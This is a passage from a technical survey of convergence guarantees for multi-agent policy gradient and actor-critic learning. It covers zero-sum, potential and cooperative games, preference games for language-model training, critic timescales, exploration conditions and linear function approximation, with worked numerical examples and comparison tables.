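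The proof relies on a change of variables. A player's expected payoff is linear in the products of its action probabilities along each path through the game, although it is not concave in the probabilities themselves. A suitable regulariser makes the payoff strongly concave in these products. If the players reach every information set with at least some minimum probability, converting the products back into action probabilities does not magnify errors too much. Together these facts give the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition for each player, a strong form of gradient domination that unregularised zero-sum Markov games lack.

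The minimum probability comes from an exploration rule. Before some games, a player picks one of its information sets at random and then plays the actions that lead there. This rule replaces the assumption of a bounded mismatch coefficient. Learning is still asymmetric, since the players take turns and one learns faster than the other.

These theorems leave the bias of the regulariser in place unless its weight is small. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, keep the weight fixed and change what the penalty refers to. The players first solve a game in which they pay for moving away from a reference policy. The solution becomes the next reference, and they start again. If $\rho$ is the old reference, $\rho'$ the new one and $z^\star$ an equilibrium, then with KL divergence as the penalty

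$$\mathrm{KL}(z^\star\|\rho')\le\mathrm{KL}(z^\star\|\rho)-\mathrm{KL}(\rho'\|\rho).$$

Each round brings the reference closer to equilibrium by at least the amount it moved, and it stops moving only at an equilibrium. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it covers an idealised version of the method that solves each round exactly over complete plans for the whole game.

The practical algorithm adds the penalty to an ordinary policy gradient objective for neural networks and has no guarantee of its own. In tests on Leduc poker and hidden-information versions of Hex and noughts and crosses, its policies were about as hard to exploit as those of earlier methods that learn from sampled play, or harder. In direct play at Battleship and no-limit Texas Hold'em, it did about as well as its opponents or better. An earlier method of the same kind is based on Neural Replicator Dynamics, the update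 that drops the softmax derivative. Yu and colleagues cite a 2025 benchmark in which that method did worse than plain policy gradient, and they suspect its less mature update rule is the cause.

### Preference games for language models

Developers often train language models on human judgements of which of two responses is better. The standard approach gives each response a score, which assumes that preferences are transitive. Groups of people can violate this by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. An alternative is to treat training as a zero-sum game between two policies, where each produces a response and the policy whose response people prefer wins. People prefer an equilibrium policy's responses at least half the time, whatever policy it competes against.

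The difficulties described above matter here because a developer wants to deploy the final model, not an average of all the models from training. Most existing methods also pull the policy towards a reference model, which biases the result. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead uses optimistic multiplicative weights without regularisation. It proves that the last iterate converges linearly after an initial phase, provided that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. The equilibrium need not be unique.

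Chen and colleagues also improve how the bound on the initial phase depends on the game. Let $m$ be the number of responses and $p$ the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the method approaches. The earlier bound contains a factor $m^{4/p}$, which is $10^{40}$ for ten equally likely responses. The new bound is polynomial in $m$ and $1/p$. During the initial phase the policy can oscillate, and the probability of a good response may become exponentially small. They show that this probability then grows back exponentially fast, so the delay stays moderate.

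The condition on the equilibrium is hard for language models to meet. If people prefer every other response to some response $r$, then $r$ has probability zero in every equilibrium, and a model could write many such responses. The method did well in experiments with tabular and neural policies, but the theorem covers only tabular policies with exact preference probabilities.

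## Learned critics in games

Most of the theorems so far assume that every player knows its exact advantages. In practice, a player has to estimate them from its own rewards while the other players keep changing their policies. Estimation is easier with a single agent, because the critic's target moves only when the agent changes its own policy.

### A target that moves

To take a natural policy gradient (NPG) step, player $i$ needs $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$, the Q-value of its own action averaged over the others' current policies. It can learn this average from its own experience, but each sample reflects the policies the others had at the time, so old samples become outdated as those policies change.

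Suppose a door opens only when two players push together, and opening it gives a reward of 1. The first player's critic estimates the value of pushing as $q$. After each push by that player, the critic uses the reward $r$ to update $q\leftarrow q+\alpha(r-q)$, with $\alpha=0.01$. Meanwhile, the second player's probability of pushing falls by 0.0001 per round, from 0.9 to 0.1. If the first player pushes in half of the rounds, the estimate ends at about 0.12 on average, close to the true value of 0.1. If the first player pushes in only one round out of a hundred, the estimate still averages about 0.65 at the end.

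The estimate for an action with probability $p$ trails its target by roughly the target's change per round divided by $\alpha p$. The lag grows as $p$ shrinks, so a player that rarely tries an action has an outdated estimate of its value. A larger $\alpha$ shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier. With $\alpha=0.01$, the random error has a standard deviation of up to 0.035. Both errors are small only if $\alpha$ is small and the policies change by much less than $\alpha$ per round.

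A player that sees the others' actions has an easier problem because it can learn the value of every joint action. These values never change in a game with one state, so only the player's estimate of how often the others choose each action can go out of date. With several states, the values change too, because they include future rewards that depend on everyone's policies. The learners discussed below do not see the others' actions.

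### One actor-critic loop

Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a direct extension of single-agent natural actor-critic. In their setting, $n$ agents cooperate to maximise the sum of their rewards. Each agent $i$ observes only a local state $s_i$ and a reward $r_i$ that depends on its own state and action. It repeats the following loop:

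1. **Sample.** The agent draws an action $a_i$ from its policy, receives $r_i$ and observes its next local state $s_i'$.
2. **Update the critic.** It moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state:
$$Q_i(s_i,a_i)\leftarrow Q_i(s_i,a_i)+\alpha_k\Big[r_i+\gamma\sum_{a'}\pi_i(a'\mid s_i')\,Q_i(s_i',a')-Q_i(s_i,a_i)\Big].$$
3. **Update the actor.** After $K$ rounds of the first two steps, it adds $\eta_t Q_i$ to its softmax parameters, which is an NPG step. The critic then starts again from zero.

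The second step is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1 and the next state has an estimated value of 3. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha_k=0.1$, the target is $1+0.9\times3=3.7$, and the estimate rises to 2.17. This target varies less than a REINFORCE estimate because it uses the critic's estimate of future rewards, but it is biased until the critic has learned the values of later states.

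All agents keep their policies fixed during the $K$ rounds, so the critics' targets don't change. For a single agent, the critic's error after $K$ samples is of order $1/\sqrt K$, so an accuracy of $\epsilon$ takes order $1/\epsilon^2$ samples. With suitably growing step sizes, the actor's error shrinks by a factor $\gamma$ per update, so the number of actor updates grows only like $\log(1/\epsilon)$. The total number of samples is therefore of order $1/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues report this as the best rate for single-agent natural actor-critic, and lower bounds rule out a better order.

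This schedule does not carry over to games in general. Large simultaneous steps can leave everyone worse off, as with the two drivers who keep switching roads together. The players also have to agree beforehand to pause their policy updates at the same time.

### When agents barely affect one another

Jin and colleagues can use growing steps because they compare the environment with one in which the agents do not interact at all. In a separable environment, each agent's next local state depends only on its own state and action. The dependence level $\mathcal E$ is the smallest total variation distance, in the worst state and joint action, between the true transition probabilities and those of any separable environment. With high probability, the final joint policy's Q-values are within

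$$\frac{C\,n}{(1-\gamma)^2\sqrt K}+\frac{4n\gamma^{T-1}}{(1-\gamma)^2}+\frac{8n\gamma\,\mathcal E}{(1-\gamma)^4}$$

of the best possible ones after $T$ actor updates, where $C$ collects logarithms and constants of the environment. The first term is the critic's error and the second is the actor's. More data cannot reduce the third. The bound concerns the best joint policy and not just an equilibrium, which is more than the theorems for potential games promise.

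But the third term is small only if the agents are almost independent. At $\gamma=0.9$ it is $72{,}000\,n\,\mathcal E$, whereas no Q-value can exceed $10n$, so the guarantee is uninformative unless $\mathcal E$ is below about 0.00014. In the experiment by Jin and colleagues, three agents had two local states each, and two of them could share information and act as one agent. The three possible pairings had dependence levels of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. Learning worked best with the pairing that had the lowest level, so the dependence level seems to be a useful guide even when the bound is uninformative.

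The theorem also assumes that the total reward is a sum of separate rewards for each agent. This assumption fails in the game where two players earn 1 at (A, A) and 10 at (B, B). The game has only one state, so $\mathcal E=0$, yet independent learners can get stuck at (A, A). Jin and colleagues extend the theorem to other rewards by adding an error for the distance from the closest such sum, which is 2.75 in this game.

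### Why the critic must be faster

The alternative to pausing is to update both the policies and the critics after every round. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, studied learners of this kind, and the same authors extended the results in *Decentralized Best-Response-Based Learning in Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2024). Both players use the same rule and see only the state and their own rewards. In a one-state game, player $i$ makes the updates

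$$\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i+\beta\big(\sigma(q_i)-\pi_i\big),\qquad q_i(a_i)\leftarrow q_i(a_i)+\alpha\big(r_i-q_i(a_i)\big),$$

the second one only for the action it has just played. Here $\sigma(q_i)$ is a smoothed best response. It puts weight $\tau$ on uniformly random play and weight $1-\tau$ on a softmax policy proportional to $\exp(q_i(a)/\tau)$.

This is an actor-critic method whose actor moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards a good response to the current estimates. An NPG actor instead adds each new estimate to those it has already accumulated.

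For payoffs between −1 and 1 and at most $m$ actions per player, Chen and colleagues bound the expected sum of the two players' possible gains after $K$ rounds by

$$20\sqrt m\,K(1-\beta)^K+\frac{2m\alpha}{\tau}+\frac{32\,m^{3/2}\sqrt\alpha}{\tau^{3/2}}+\frac{40\,m^3}{\tau^2}\,\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+18\,m\tau .$$

The first term measures the remaining effect of the starting point. The next two come mainly from noise in the critic and shrink with $\alpha$. The fourth is the drift of the critic's target, which depends on the ratio of the two step sizes. The last is the bias from smoothing and random play.

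A bias of order $\epsilon$ requires $\tau\sim\epsilon$. The noise term then requires a critic step size $\alpha\sim\epsilon^5$, and the drift term requires $\beta/\alpha\sim\epsilon^3$, where $\beta$ is the actor's step size. So $\beta\sim\epsilon^8$, and the policy needs order $1/\epsilon^8$ rounds, up to logarithms, to move away from its starting point. At $\epsilon=0.1$, the critic's step is a thousand times the actor's, and the total is $10^8$ rounds before constants. With constants, the bound for a two-by-two game is about $10^{27}$ rounds.

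Random play is essential to this result. The 2023 work used the softmax response alone and obtained bounds of order $1/\epsilon$ in one-state games and $1/\epsilon^2$ in Markov games, but only "up to a smoothing bias" that does not shrink with more data. Removing the bias requires a small $\tau$, and softmax then plays poor actions extremely rarely. For two actions and $\tau=0.05$, the proof's lower bound on each action's probability is only $4\times10^{-18}$. The critic's information about such an action is then badly out of date, and the bound becomes exponential in $1/\epsilon$. With random play of weight $\tau$, every action has probability at least $\tau/m$.

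### Two critics at different speeds

In Chen and colleagues' method for games with several states, each player also keeps an estimate, $v_i(s)$, of the long-term value of each state. The target for $q_i$ becomes $r_i+\gamma v_i(s')$. The players hold $v_i$ fixed for $K$ rounds while they learn $q_i$ and $\pi_i$, then set $v_i(s)$ to the average of $q_i(s,\cdot)$ under the current policy. The critic $q_i$ changes fastest, the policy more slowly, and $v_i$ slowest.

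This explains why the critic is faster than the actor in some methods but slower in the zero-sum methods with smooth value updates. Zhang and colleagues describe their slowly changing Q-estimate as "resembling a *critic*". The fast estimate tracks what the opponent currently does, while the slow one keeps the game in each state nearly constant as the players learn it. *Actor-Dual-Critic Dynamics for Zero-sum and Identical-Interest Stochastic Games* (2026) gives each agent both a fast critic for the response to immediate payoffs and a slow critic for long-term values. It covers zero-sum games and games in which all players share one reward, and leaves function approximation to future work.

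Separate value estimates create a problem of their own. In a zero-sum game the two players' true values add up to zero, but their estimates $v_1$ and $v_2$ need not. The game that the players learn in each state is then not exactly zero-sum. Let $e_t$ be the largest absolute value of $v_1(s)+v_2(s)$ over the states after $t$ value updates. Chen and colleagues show that

$$e_{t+1}\le\gamma e_t+2\,(\text{critic error}),$$

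so the mismatch would die out if the critics were exact. However, the critic's error depends on how much the policies move, and the mismatch itself makes the policies move more. In the proof for softmax responses, this feedback adds a term of order $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}\,e_t$. The mismatch shrinks only if $\gamma$ plus a constant times $\sqrt{\beta/\alpha}$ is below 1, so the critic has to be faster than the actor here too.

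With added random play, the full method reaches an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the Markov game using on the order of $1/\epsilon^8$ samples, up to logarithmic factors. It also learns a best response to an opponent with a fixed policy within the same number of samples. Chen and colleagues consider neither bound tight.

### Faster rates through agreed stages

*A Natural Actor-Critic Framework for Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Alacaoglu, Viano and colleagues, 2022) obtains much better rates by letting the players coordinate in advance. Its method splits the game into a sequence of single-agent problems and zero-sum matrix games. It solves the single-agent problems with policy mirror descent, the family that includes NPG, using TD learning as the critic. It solves the matrix games with a stochastic method that extrapolates from the last two gradients, like the optimistic methods for exact payoffs.

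The players have to agree on an "etiquette" that fixes who does what in each stage. This is easy in self-play, where one developer controls both sides, but opponents with separate interests may not follow it. During play, the players observe the joint reward and the next state, but not each other's actions or policies.

The method of Alacaoglu and colleagues needs order $1/\epsilon^2$ samples, the same as for a single agent, if every action's probability stays above a fixed positive number. When they drop this assumption and add random exploration to the algorithm, the order rises to $1/\epsilon^4$. In experiments on a two-player bandit problem and the board game Alesia, their method did better than a variant of optimistic gradient descent-ascent.

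The comparison with $1/\epsilon^8$ therefore involves two changes. Agreed stages keep the critic's target fixed, and the assumption about action probabilities removes the need for extra samples to explore. The difference between $1/\epsilon^2$ and $1/\epsilon^4$ comes from the second change alone.

### Potential games

In potential games, players can run a fast critic and a slow actor without any agreed stages. *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games* (Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies players who know only the states and their own actions, and do not know whether other players exist. After every round, each player makes a TD update to its estimate for the action it has just taken, and moves its policy in that state a small step towards the action with the highest estimate. It draws its next action from a mixture of this policy and uniformly random play.

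The step sizes depend on how often the player has visited a state or tried an action, and they can differ between players as long as their ratios stay bounded. The actor's step size must eventually become negligible compared with the critic's. For example, if the critic used $n^{-0.6}$ and the actor $1/n$ after $n$ visits, the critic's step would be about 250 times the actor's after a million visits.

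The proof analyzes the fast critic updates and the slow policy updates separately. The policies are almost constant on the critic's timescale, so TD learning converges to their Q-values. The critic is therefore effectively always accurate on the slower timescale, where the policies follow a continuous-time best-response process. In that process, the potential rises at a rate at least proportional to the sum of the players' Nash gaps, so it stops rising only at an equilibrium. This proves that the policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1.

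Unlike softmax NPG, best-response steps give probability to the best action even if it had none before, so the theorem needs neither the constant $c$ nor isolated stationary policies. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and Maheshwari and colleagues leave a finite-time analysis to future work.

The constant weight on random play also seems to cause a bias that the theorem does not account for. A player's rewards depend on everything the others do, including their random actions, so its critic learns the value of responding to those actions too. In the 3-by-2 game from the softmax section, row 3 is the best reply only if the second player chooses column 1 more than 96.6% of the time. With 10% random play, column 1 can reach at most 95%. The first player's estimates then favour row 2, and the players settle on row 2 and column 1. If they later stopped playing randomly, the first player could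 gain 0.04 by switching to row 3. Exact convergence would require the random play to fade out. Chen and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by counting random play as part of the policy, so its effect appears in their bound.

### Visiting every state

A critic also needs data from every state, but a player's opponent may be able to keep it away from some of them. Convergence theorems therefore usually assume that the Markov chain of states is irreducible (every state can be reached from every other) and aperiodic (visits do not follow a fixed cycle). Together these conditions imply that the chain mixes, meaning that the starting state gradually stops affecting where the players are. Successive samples are correlated, so if the policies change faster than the chain mixes, the critic's data reflect outdated state frequencies.

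Chen and colleagues require both conditions for every pair of deterministic policies. This excludes any game in which the players can avoid some state forever. In the remaining games, every state receives at least a fixed share $\mu_{\min}$ of the visits under all policies. The bound depends on $1/\mu_{\min}$, but its power of $\epsilon$ is the same in all of these games.

Jin and colleagues make the even stronger assumption that the frequency of every state-action pair stays above a fixed positive minimum under all joint policies. Taken literally, this is impossible with two or more actions, because a deterministic policy takes only one action in each state. The assumption can hold only for the policies that occur during training, and NPG with growing step sizes quickly makes those nearly deterministic. They suggest mixing in random actions in practice, but their theorem does not account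 for the effect of doing so.

*Learning Nash Equilibria in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2023) uses a three-state example to show why conditions that must hold for all policies are restrictive. One state receives a share $\xi/(4+2\xi)$ of the visits, where $\xi$ is the probability of the action that leads towards it. The share is 0.25% at $\xi=0.01$ and tends to zero as $\xi$ does, so no positive lower bound on the share holds for all policies.

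Their own method requires only that some pair of policies, which the players need not know, makes the chain irreducible and aperiodic. It resembles Chen and colleagues' method but replaces the entropy in the smoothed best response with Tsallis entropy, which here means adding $\frac4\eta\sum_a\sqrt{\pi(a)}$ to the expected payoff. An action's probability then falls with the square of its disadvantage instead of exponentially. If one of two actions is worse by 1, its probability is about $2\times10^{-9}$ with ordinary entropy and $\tau=0.05$, and about 0.0016 with Tsallis entropy of comparable strength ($\eta=48$).

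The weaker assumption makes the bound much larger. Let $r$ be the number of steps within which the unknown good pair of policies can reach any state from any other. Each player gives every action a probability of at least order $\epsilon^2$, so any particular pair of moves has probability at least of order $\epsilon^4$, and any sequence of $r$ pairs has probability at least of order $\epsilon^{4r}$. The inverse of this last probability enters the bound to the sixth power, and the final bound is of order $1/\epsilon^{24r+28}$ samples. Even for $r=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is $10^{52}$. The bound is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ for any given game, but its exponent grows with $r$.

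Maheshwari and colleagues similarly require at least one joint action that makes the Markov chain of states irreducible and aperiodic if the players always repeat it. Because every player keeps playing at random with a fixed probability, the players take this joint action repeatedly and visit every state infinitely often, which is enough for convergence in the limit.

The table gives sample complexities up to logarithmic factors.

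| Learner | Game | Coordination | Exploration condition | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alacaoglu and colleagues | zero-sum | agreed stages | action probabilities bounded below | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Alacaoglu and colleagues, with random exploration | zero-sum | agreed stages | exploration built into the algorithm | $1/\epsilon^4$ |
| Chen and colleagues | zero-sum | simultaneous value updates | chain mixes under all policies | $1/\epsilon^8$ |
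| Ouhamma and Kamgarpour | zero-sum | simultaneous value updates | chain mixes under one policy pair | $1/\epsilon^{24r+28}$ |
| Maheshwari and colleagues | potential | none | chain mixes under one joint action | no rate |
| Jin and colleagues | cooperative | simultaneous policy updates | all state-action pairs keep recurring | $1/\epsilon^2$, plus dependence error |

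## Linear function approximation

In a log-linear policy, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta\cdot\phi(s,a))$, where $\phi(s,a)$ is a vector of $d$ features and $\theta$ has one weight per feature. For a single agent, the features need to fit the Q-values well only at the states that one good policy visits. In a game, both the Q-values and the good policy change as the other players learn.

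### The single-agent theorem

For log-linear policies, a natural policy gradient (NPG) step amounts to a least-squares regression. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a variant called Q-NPG, which fits the current Q-values with a linear function of the features and adds the fitted weights to the parameters:

$$w_t\approx\arg\min_{\|w\|\le W}\mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim d_t}\big[(Q_t(s,a)-w\cdot\phi(s,a))^2\big],\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\eta\,w_t.$$

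Here $d_t$ is the distribution of state-action pairs the agent visits under its current policy. With one feature per pair, the fit is exact and the update is again multiplicative weights. Plain NPG fits advantages instead of Q-values. In the tabular case both give the same policy, but with general features they are guaranteed to agree only if the fit is exact.

To collect data, the agent starts from a state-action pair drawn from a distribution $\nu$ and stops at each step with probability $1-\gamma$. It records the pair where it stops, then continues from that pair with the same stopping rule and adds up the undiscounted rewards. The random stopping replaces discounting, so the sum is an unbiased estimate of the recorded pair's Q-value. One estimate takes $2/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, or 20 at $\gamma=0.9$.

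Let $\pi^\star$ be any policy to compare with, and let $B$ bound the length of the feature vectors. With a suitable step size, the expected gap of the best iterate, $\mathbb E[\min_{t<T}(V^{\pi^\star}(\rho)-V_t(\rho))]$, is at most

$$\underbrace{\frac{BW}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A|}{T}}}_{\text{optimisation}}+\underbrace{\sqrt{\frac{4|\mathcal A|\,\kappa\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^3}}}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{\frac{\sqrt{4|\mathcal A|\,\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}}{1-\gamma}}_{\text{transfer}}.$$

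The bound on the optimisation error comes from the fixed-comparator half of the tabular proof. Each step changes an action's log-probability by $\eta$ times its fitted advantage, up to an error of order $\eta^2$, and the divergences from $\pi^\star$ telescope as before. But a step based on a poor fit can lower the value, so the proof can no longer guarantee improvement at each step and loses the $1/T$ rate. With four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and features of length 1, Q-values can be as large as 10, so $W$ has to be about 10. The bound then requires 2.8 million steps to bring the optimisation error down to 0.1, compared with 2,000 in the tabular case.

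The quantity $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ measures how much worse the fitted weights are than the best weights on the agent's own data. The proof needs accuracy at the states that $\pi^\star$ visits, and the relative condition number converts one into the other:

$$\kappa=\sup_w\frac{w^\top\Sigma_\star w}{w^\top\Sigma_\nu w},\qquad \Sigma=\mathbb E[\phi\phi^\top].$$

The matrix $\Sigma_\star$ averages over the states that $\pi^\star$ visits, with uniformly random actions, and $\Sigma_\nu$ averages over the starting distribution. The ratio compares them along directions in feature space, so $\nu$ may leave out most states as long as it covers the directions present in $\Sigma_\star$. Agarwal and colleagues show that some $\nu$ supported on at most $d^2$ state-action pairs gives $\kappa\le d$. The feature vectors of these pairs lie on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid that contains all the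 feature vectors, so finding the pairs requires no knowledge of the rewards, the transitions or $\pi^\star$. With ten features and a million states, this choice of $\nu$ keeps $\kappa$ to at most 10, while the mismatch coefficient for a uniform start can be as large as a million.

The transfer error $\epsilon_{\text{bias}}$ remains even with unlimited data. It is the mean squared error, at the states $\pi^\star$ visits, of the weights that fit best at the states the agent visits. In the example, it contributes $40\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{bias}}}$ to the bound, so keeping this term below 0.1 requires a typical error of at most 0.0025 in Q-values that can reach 10. The transfer error is zero in the tabular case and for linear MDPs, in which the features capture the rewards and transitions exactly. If we know only how well the features fit on the agent's own data, the bound on the transfer error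 again includes the mismatch coefficient, so good feature coverage limits the effect of noise but not that of a poor fit.

When the regression uses stochastic gradient steps, the estimation term decreases as $N^{-1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of samples per update. Reaching accuracy $\epsilon$ then takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ updates with $1/\epsilon^4$ samples each, or $1/\epsilon^6$ samples in total. An exact least-squares fit reduces the total to order $1/\epsilon^4$ under further conditions on the features.

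### What the features must fit in a game

In a game, player $i$ regresses its averaged Q-value $\bar Q_i(s,a_i)$ on features $\phi_i(s,a_i)$ of its own action. Features that fit this target well at the start of training can fit it poorly later. In the 3-by-2 game from the softmax section, the expected rewards of the three rows are $0.14-1.14q$, $0.15+0.01q$ and $1.2q-1$ when the column player chooses column 1 with probability $q$. Suppose the row player has a single feature, equal to the rewards under uniform play: −0.43, 0.155 and −0.4. At $q=1/2$ the fit is perfect. At $q=1$ the true rewards are −1, 0.16 and 0.2, but the best fit gives −0.44, 0.16 and −0.41, which puts row 3 well below row 2 even though row 3 is the best reply. The policy class is also too limited, because row 3's feature lies between those of the other two rows and so no weight makes row 3 the most likely action.

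Two features, the rewards against each column, fit the target for every $q$, and would still do so if the game had a thousand rows. But the number of features needed can grow with the number of combinations of the other players' actions, up to the size of the player's own table. Nine opponents with four actions each have 262,144 combinations. In games with several states, the Q-values also depend on what the others will do later, which adds more targets.

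The comparator also changes, because each player's best reply changes as the others learn. The transfer error therefore has to be small at the states that each of these replies would visit. The bound $\kappa\le d$ is more robust, because the ellipsoid construction uses only the features and its bound holds for every distribution of states and actions at once. But each player needs its own starting distribution, because the players have different features.

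### Potential games

Ding and colleagues assume that the transfer error is zero by requiring each player's averaged Q-value to be exactly linear in that player's features for every joint policy. Features of the joint action would not work, because a player would have to average them over the other players' policies, which it does not know.

In each round, the players keep their policies fixed while they play $K$ episodes and record reward sums with random stopping times. Each player then fits its own weights by regression, adds $\eta$ times the fitted Q-values to its action probabilities and projects the result back. The players also mix in uniformly random actions with weight $\xi$. Random play costs each player an amount of order $\xi$, but without it the regression would have almost no data on rare actions. For an action with probability of order $\xi$, the typical error can be of order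 $\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{stat}}/\xi}$. The two costs balance at $\xi\sim\epsilon_{\text{stat}}^{1/3}$, and this power appears in the theorem. The mean Nash gap is at most of order

$$\frac{\kappa_\rho^2\sqrt{nA\,C_\Phi}}{(1-\gamma)^3\sqrt T}+\Big(\frac{\kappa_\rho^2\,W\!A\,n\,\epsilon_{\text{stat}}}{(1-\gamma)^5}\Big)^{1/3},$$

where $n$ is the number of players, $A$ the number of actions of each, $C_\Phi$ the range of the potential and $\kappa_\rho$ the largest mismatch coefficient over all joint policies. Since $\epsilon_{\text{stat}}$ is of order $1/K$, the players need order $1/\epsilon^3$ episodes in each of $1/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which gives the total of $1/\epsilon^5$.

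This total is smaller than the $1/\epsilon^6$ for one agent because the two results assume different regression errors. With an error of order $1/K$, the single-agent total is $1/\epsilon^4$. The game has an extra factor of $1/\epsilon$ because its agents explore with random actions, while the single agent can start an episode with any action.

As in the tabular case, the bound on the number of rounds depends on the number of states only through $\kappa_\rho$. This coefficient equals 1 if the players' actions do not affect the transitions and episodes start from the stationary distribution. For two players with four actions each, $\kappa_\rho=10$, $\gamma=0.9$, $C_\Phi=10$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about $10^{14}$, ignoring constant factors. If the players share one reward, a sharper version of the theorem lowers it to about $10^8$.

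The projection step also reduces the benefit of using features. A log-linear policy requires storing only the $d$ entries of $\theta$, however long training lasts. With projections, the action probabilities in a new state depend on every past weight vector, so a player has to store all of these vectors and repeat every projection in sequence to compute those probabilities.

### Zero-sum games under central control

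Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, use log-linear policies for both players but assume that one developer controls them during training. Their method repeats two stages:

1. It holds an estimate of every state's value fixed, which turns each state into a zero-sum matrix game. Both players take sampled NPG steps in all these games at once, and the method keeps the average of the maximising player's policies.
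2. It freezes that policy, so the opponent faces an ordinary MDP and can run single-agent NPG to find a near-best response. The value of the resulting pair of policies becomes the new estimate.

During the first stage the states come from a fixed distribution $\sigma$, and during the second the MDP does not change, so single-agent arguments apply. The price is a stronger coverage condition. The concentrability coefficient

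$$c(j)=\sup\;\max_s\frac{\Pr(s_j=s)}{\sigma(s)}$$

compares $\sigma$ with the distribution of states after $j$ steps from the start, where both players may use any policies and change them at every step. The bound contains weighted averages of these coefficients over $j$. The mismatch coefficient for one agent involves a single comparison policy, whereas $c(j)$ involves every sequence of policy pairs. In the worst case it is as large as the number of states.

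If the concentrability coefficients are constants, each stage adds an error that falls like $T^{-1/2}$ in the number $T$ of NPG steps and like $N^{-1/4}$ in the number $N$ of samples per step, plus a term for features that fit poorly. These are the same rates as in the single-agent case. The remaining error shrinks like $\gamma^K$ over $K$ repetitions, so about 44 repetitions are enough to bring $\gamma^K/(1-\gamma)$ down to 0.1 at $\gamma=0.9$. The method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^6$ samples in total, compared with $1/\epsilon^{12.5}$ for the tabular method of Daskalakis and colleagues, which does not need a central controller. Both guarantees cover only one player's policy.

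The theorem also assumes that no action's probability falls below some positive floor during the first stage. Log-linear policies keep every probability positive, but the floor can be extremely low. With four actions and the theorem's step size, 10,000 steps could reduce a probability to about $10^{-145}$. The method also has to store the parameters of every policy in the average, because an average of log-linear policies is usually not log-linear.

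### Zero-sum games with independent players

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Timescale Q-Learning with Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games*, do without central control. They extend their method with a fast critic and a slow actor from tables to features. Each player stores critic weights $w_i$ and policy weights $\theta_i$, plays action $a$ with probability proportional to $\exp(\theta_i\cdot\phi_i(s,a)/\tau)$, and updates both after every round:

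$$\theta_i\leftarrow\theta_i+\beta\,(w_i-\theta_i),\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i+\alpha\,\big[r_i+\gamma v_i(s')-w_i\cdot\phi_i(s,a_i)\big]\,\phi_i(s,a_i).$$

The player computes the state values $v_i$ from infrequently updated copies of both weight vectors. A projection keeps $w_i$ bounded. As before, $\beta$ is much smaller than $\alpha$. If $\beta$ were 1, the policy would follow the critic, and the method would resemble the deep Q-network, a standard single-agent algorithm, with linear features in place of a neural network.

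The tabular method moves the action probabilities towards a smoothed best response. With linear function approximation, the method moves the weights instead, and a straight line in the weights is a curve in the probabilities, so the tabular proof no longer works. Chen and colleagues therefore construct a new measure of progress that is defined for arbitrary real vectors, whereas the tabular one required probabilities. They obtain the first bound on the last iterate's Nash gap for independent learners that use function approximation and see only their own payoffs.

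The bound requires the features to satisfy a closure condition. If a player takes any linear estimate of its Q-values, truncates it to the possible range and computes one step of reward plus discounted future value, the result must also be exactly linear in the player's features. This must hold for every pair of policies in the class. Tabular features always satisfy the condition.

The sample bound is polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $\mathbb E[\phi_i\phi_i^\top]$ over both players and all policies in the class. But $\lambda$ can depend on $\epsilon$ through the softmax temperature $\tau$. The softmax causes a bias of order $\tau\log A/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is $139\,\tau$ for four actions and $\gamma=0.9$, so an accuracy of 0.1 requires $\tau\approx0.0007$. At this temperature, an action whose score is only 0.1 below the best has a probability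 of about $10^{-60}$. With tabular features, $\lambda$ can be no larger than the frequency of the rarest state-action pair, so a bound polynomial in $1/\lambda$ is of little use. Other features can keep $\lambda$ larger. For example, a single feature whose values all lie between 0.5 and 1 gives $\lambda\ge0.25$ however rarely the player tries some of its actions, although few games would satisfy the closure condition with such a feature.

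The table compares the four results, with sample complexities up to logarithmic factors.

| Result | Game | What the features must fit | Coverage | Guarantee | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | one agent | Q-values, at one comparator's states | $\kappa$, at most $d$ with a good start | best iterate | $1/\epsilon^6$ |
| Ding and colleagues | potential | averaged Q-values of every joint policy, exactly | mismatch over all policies | mean Nash gap | $1/\epsilon^5$ |
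| Zhao and colleagues | zero-sum | errors enter the bound | concentrability, floor on probabilities | one player's policy | $1/\epsilon^6$ |
| Chen and colleagues | zero-sum | one-step updates under every policy pair, exactly | $\lambda$ over all policies | last iterate, both players | polynomial in $1/\epsilon$ and $1/\lambda$ |

### Policies that converge while their parameters do not

Adding the same constant to all of a softmax policy's scores in a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the parameters can grow without limit even as the policy converges. Pattathil, Zhang and Ozdaglar (2023), in *Symmetric (Optimistic) Natural Policy Gradient for Multi-agent Learning with Parameter Convergence*, show that this can happen at any step size, even with entropy regularisation and only one player.

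Let $u$ be the vector of the player's expected payoffs. The entropy-regularised update that they study is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(u-\tau\log\pi-\tau).$$

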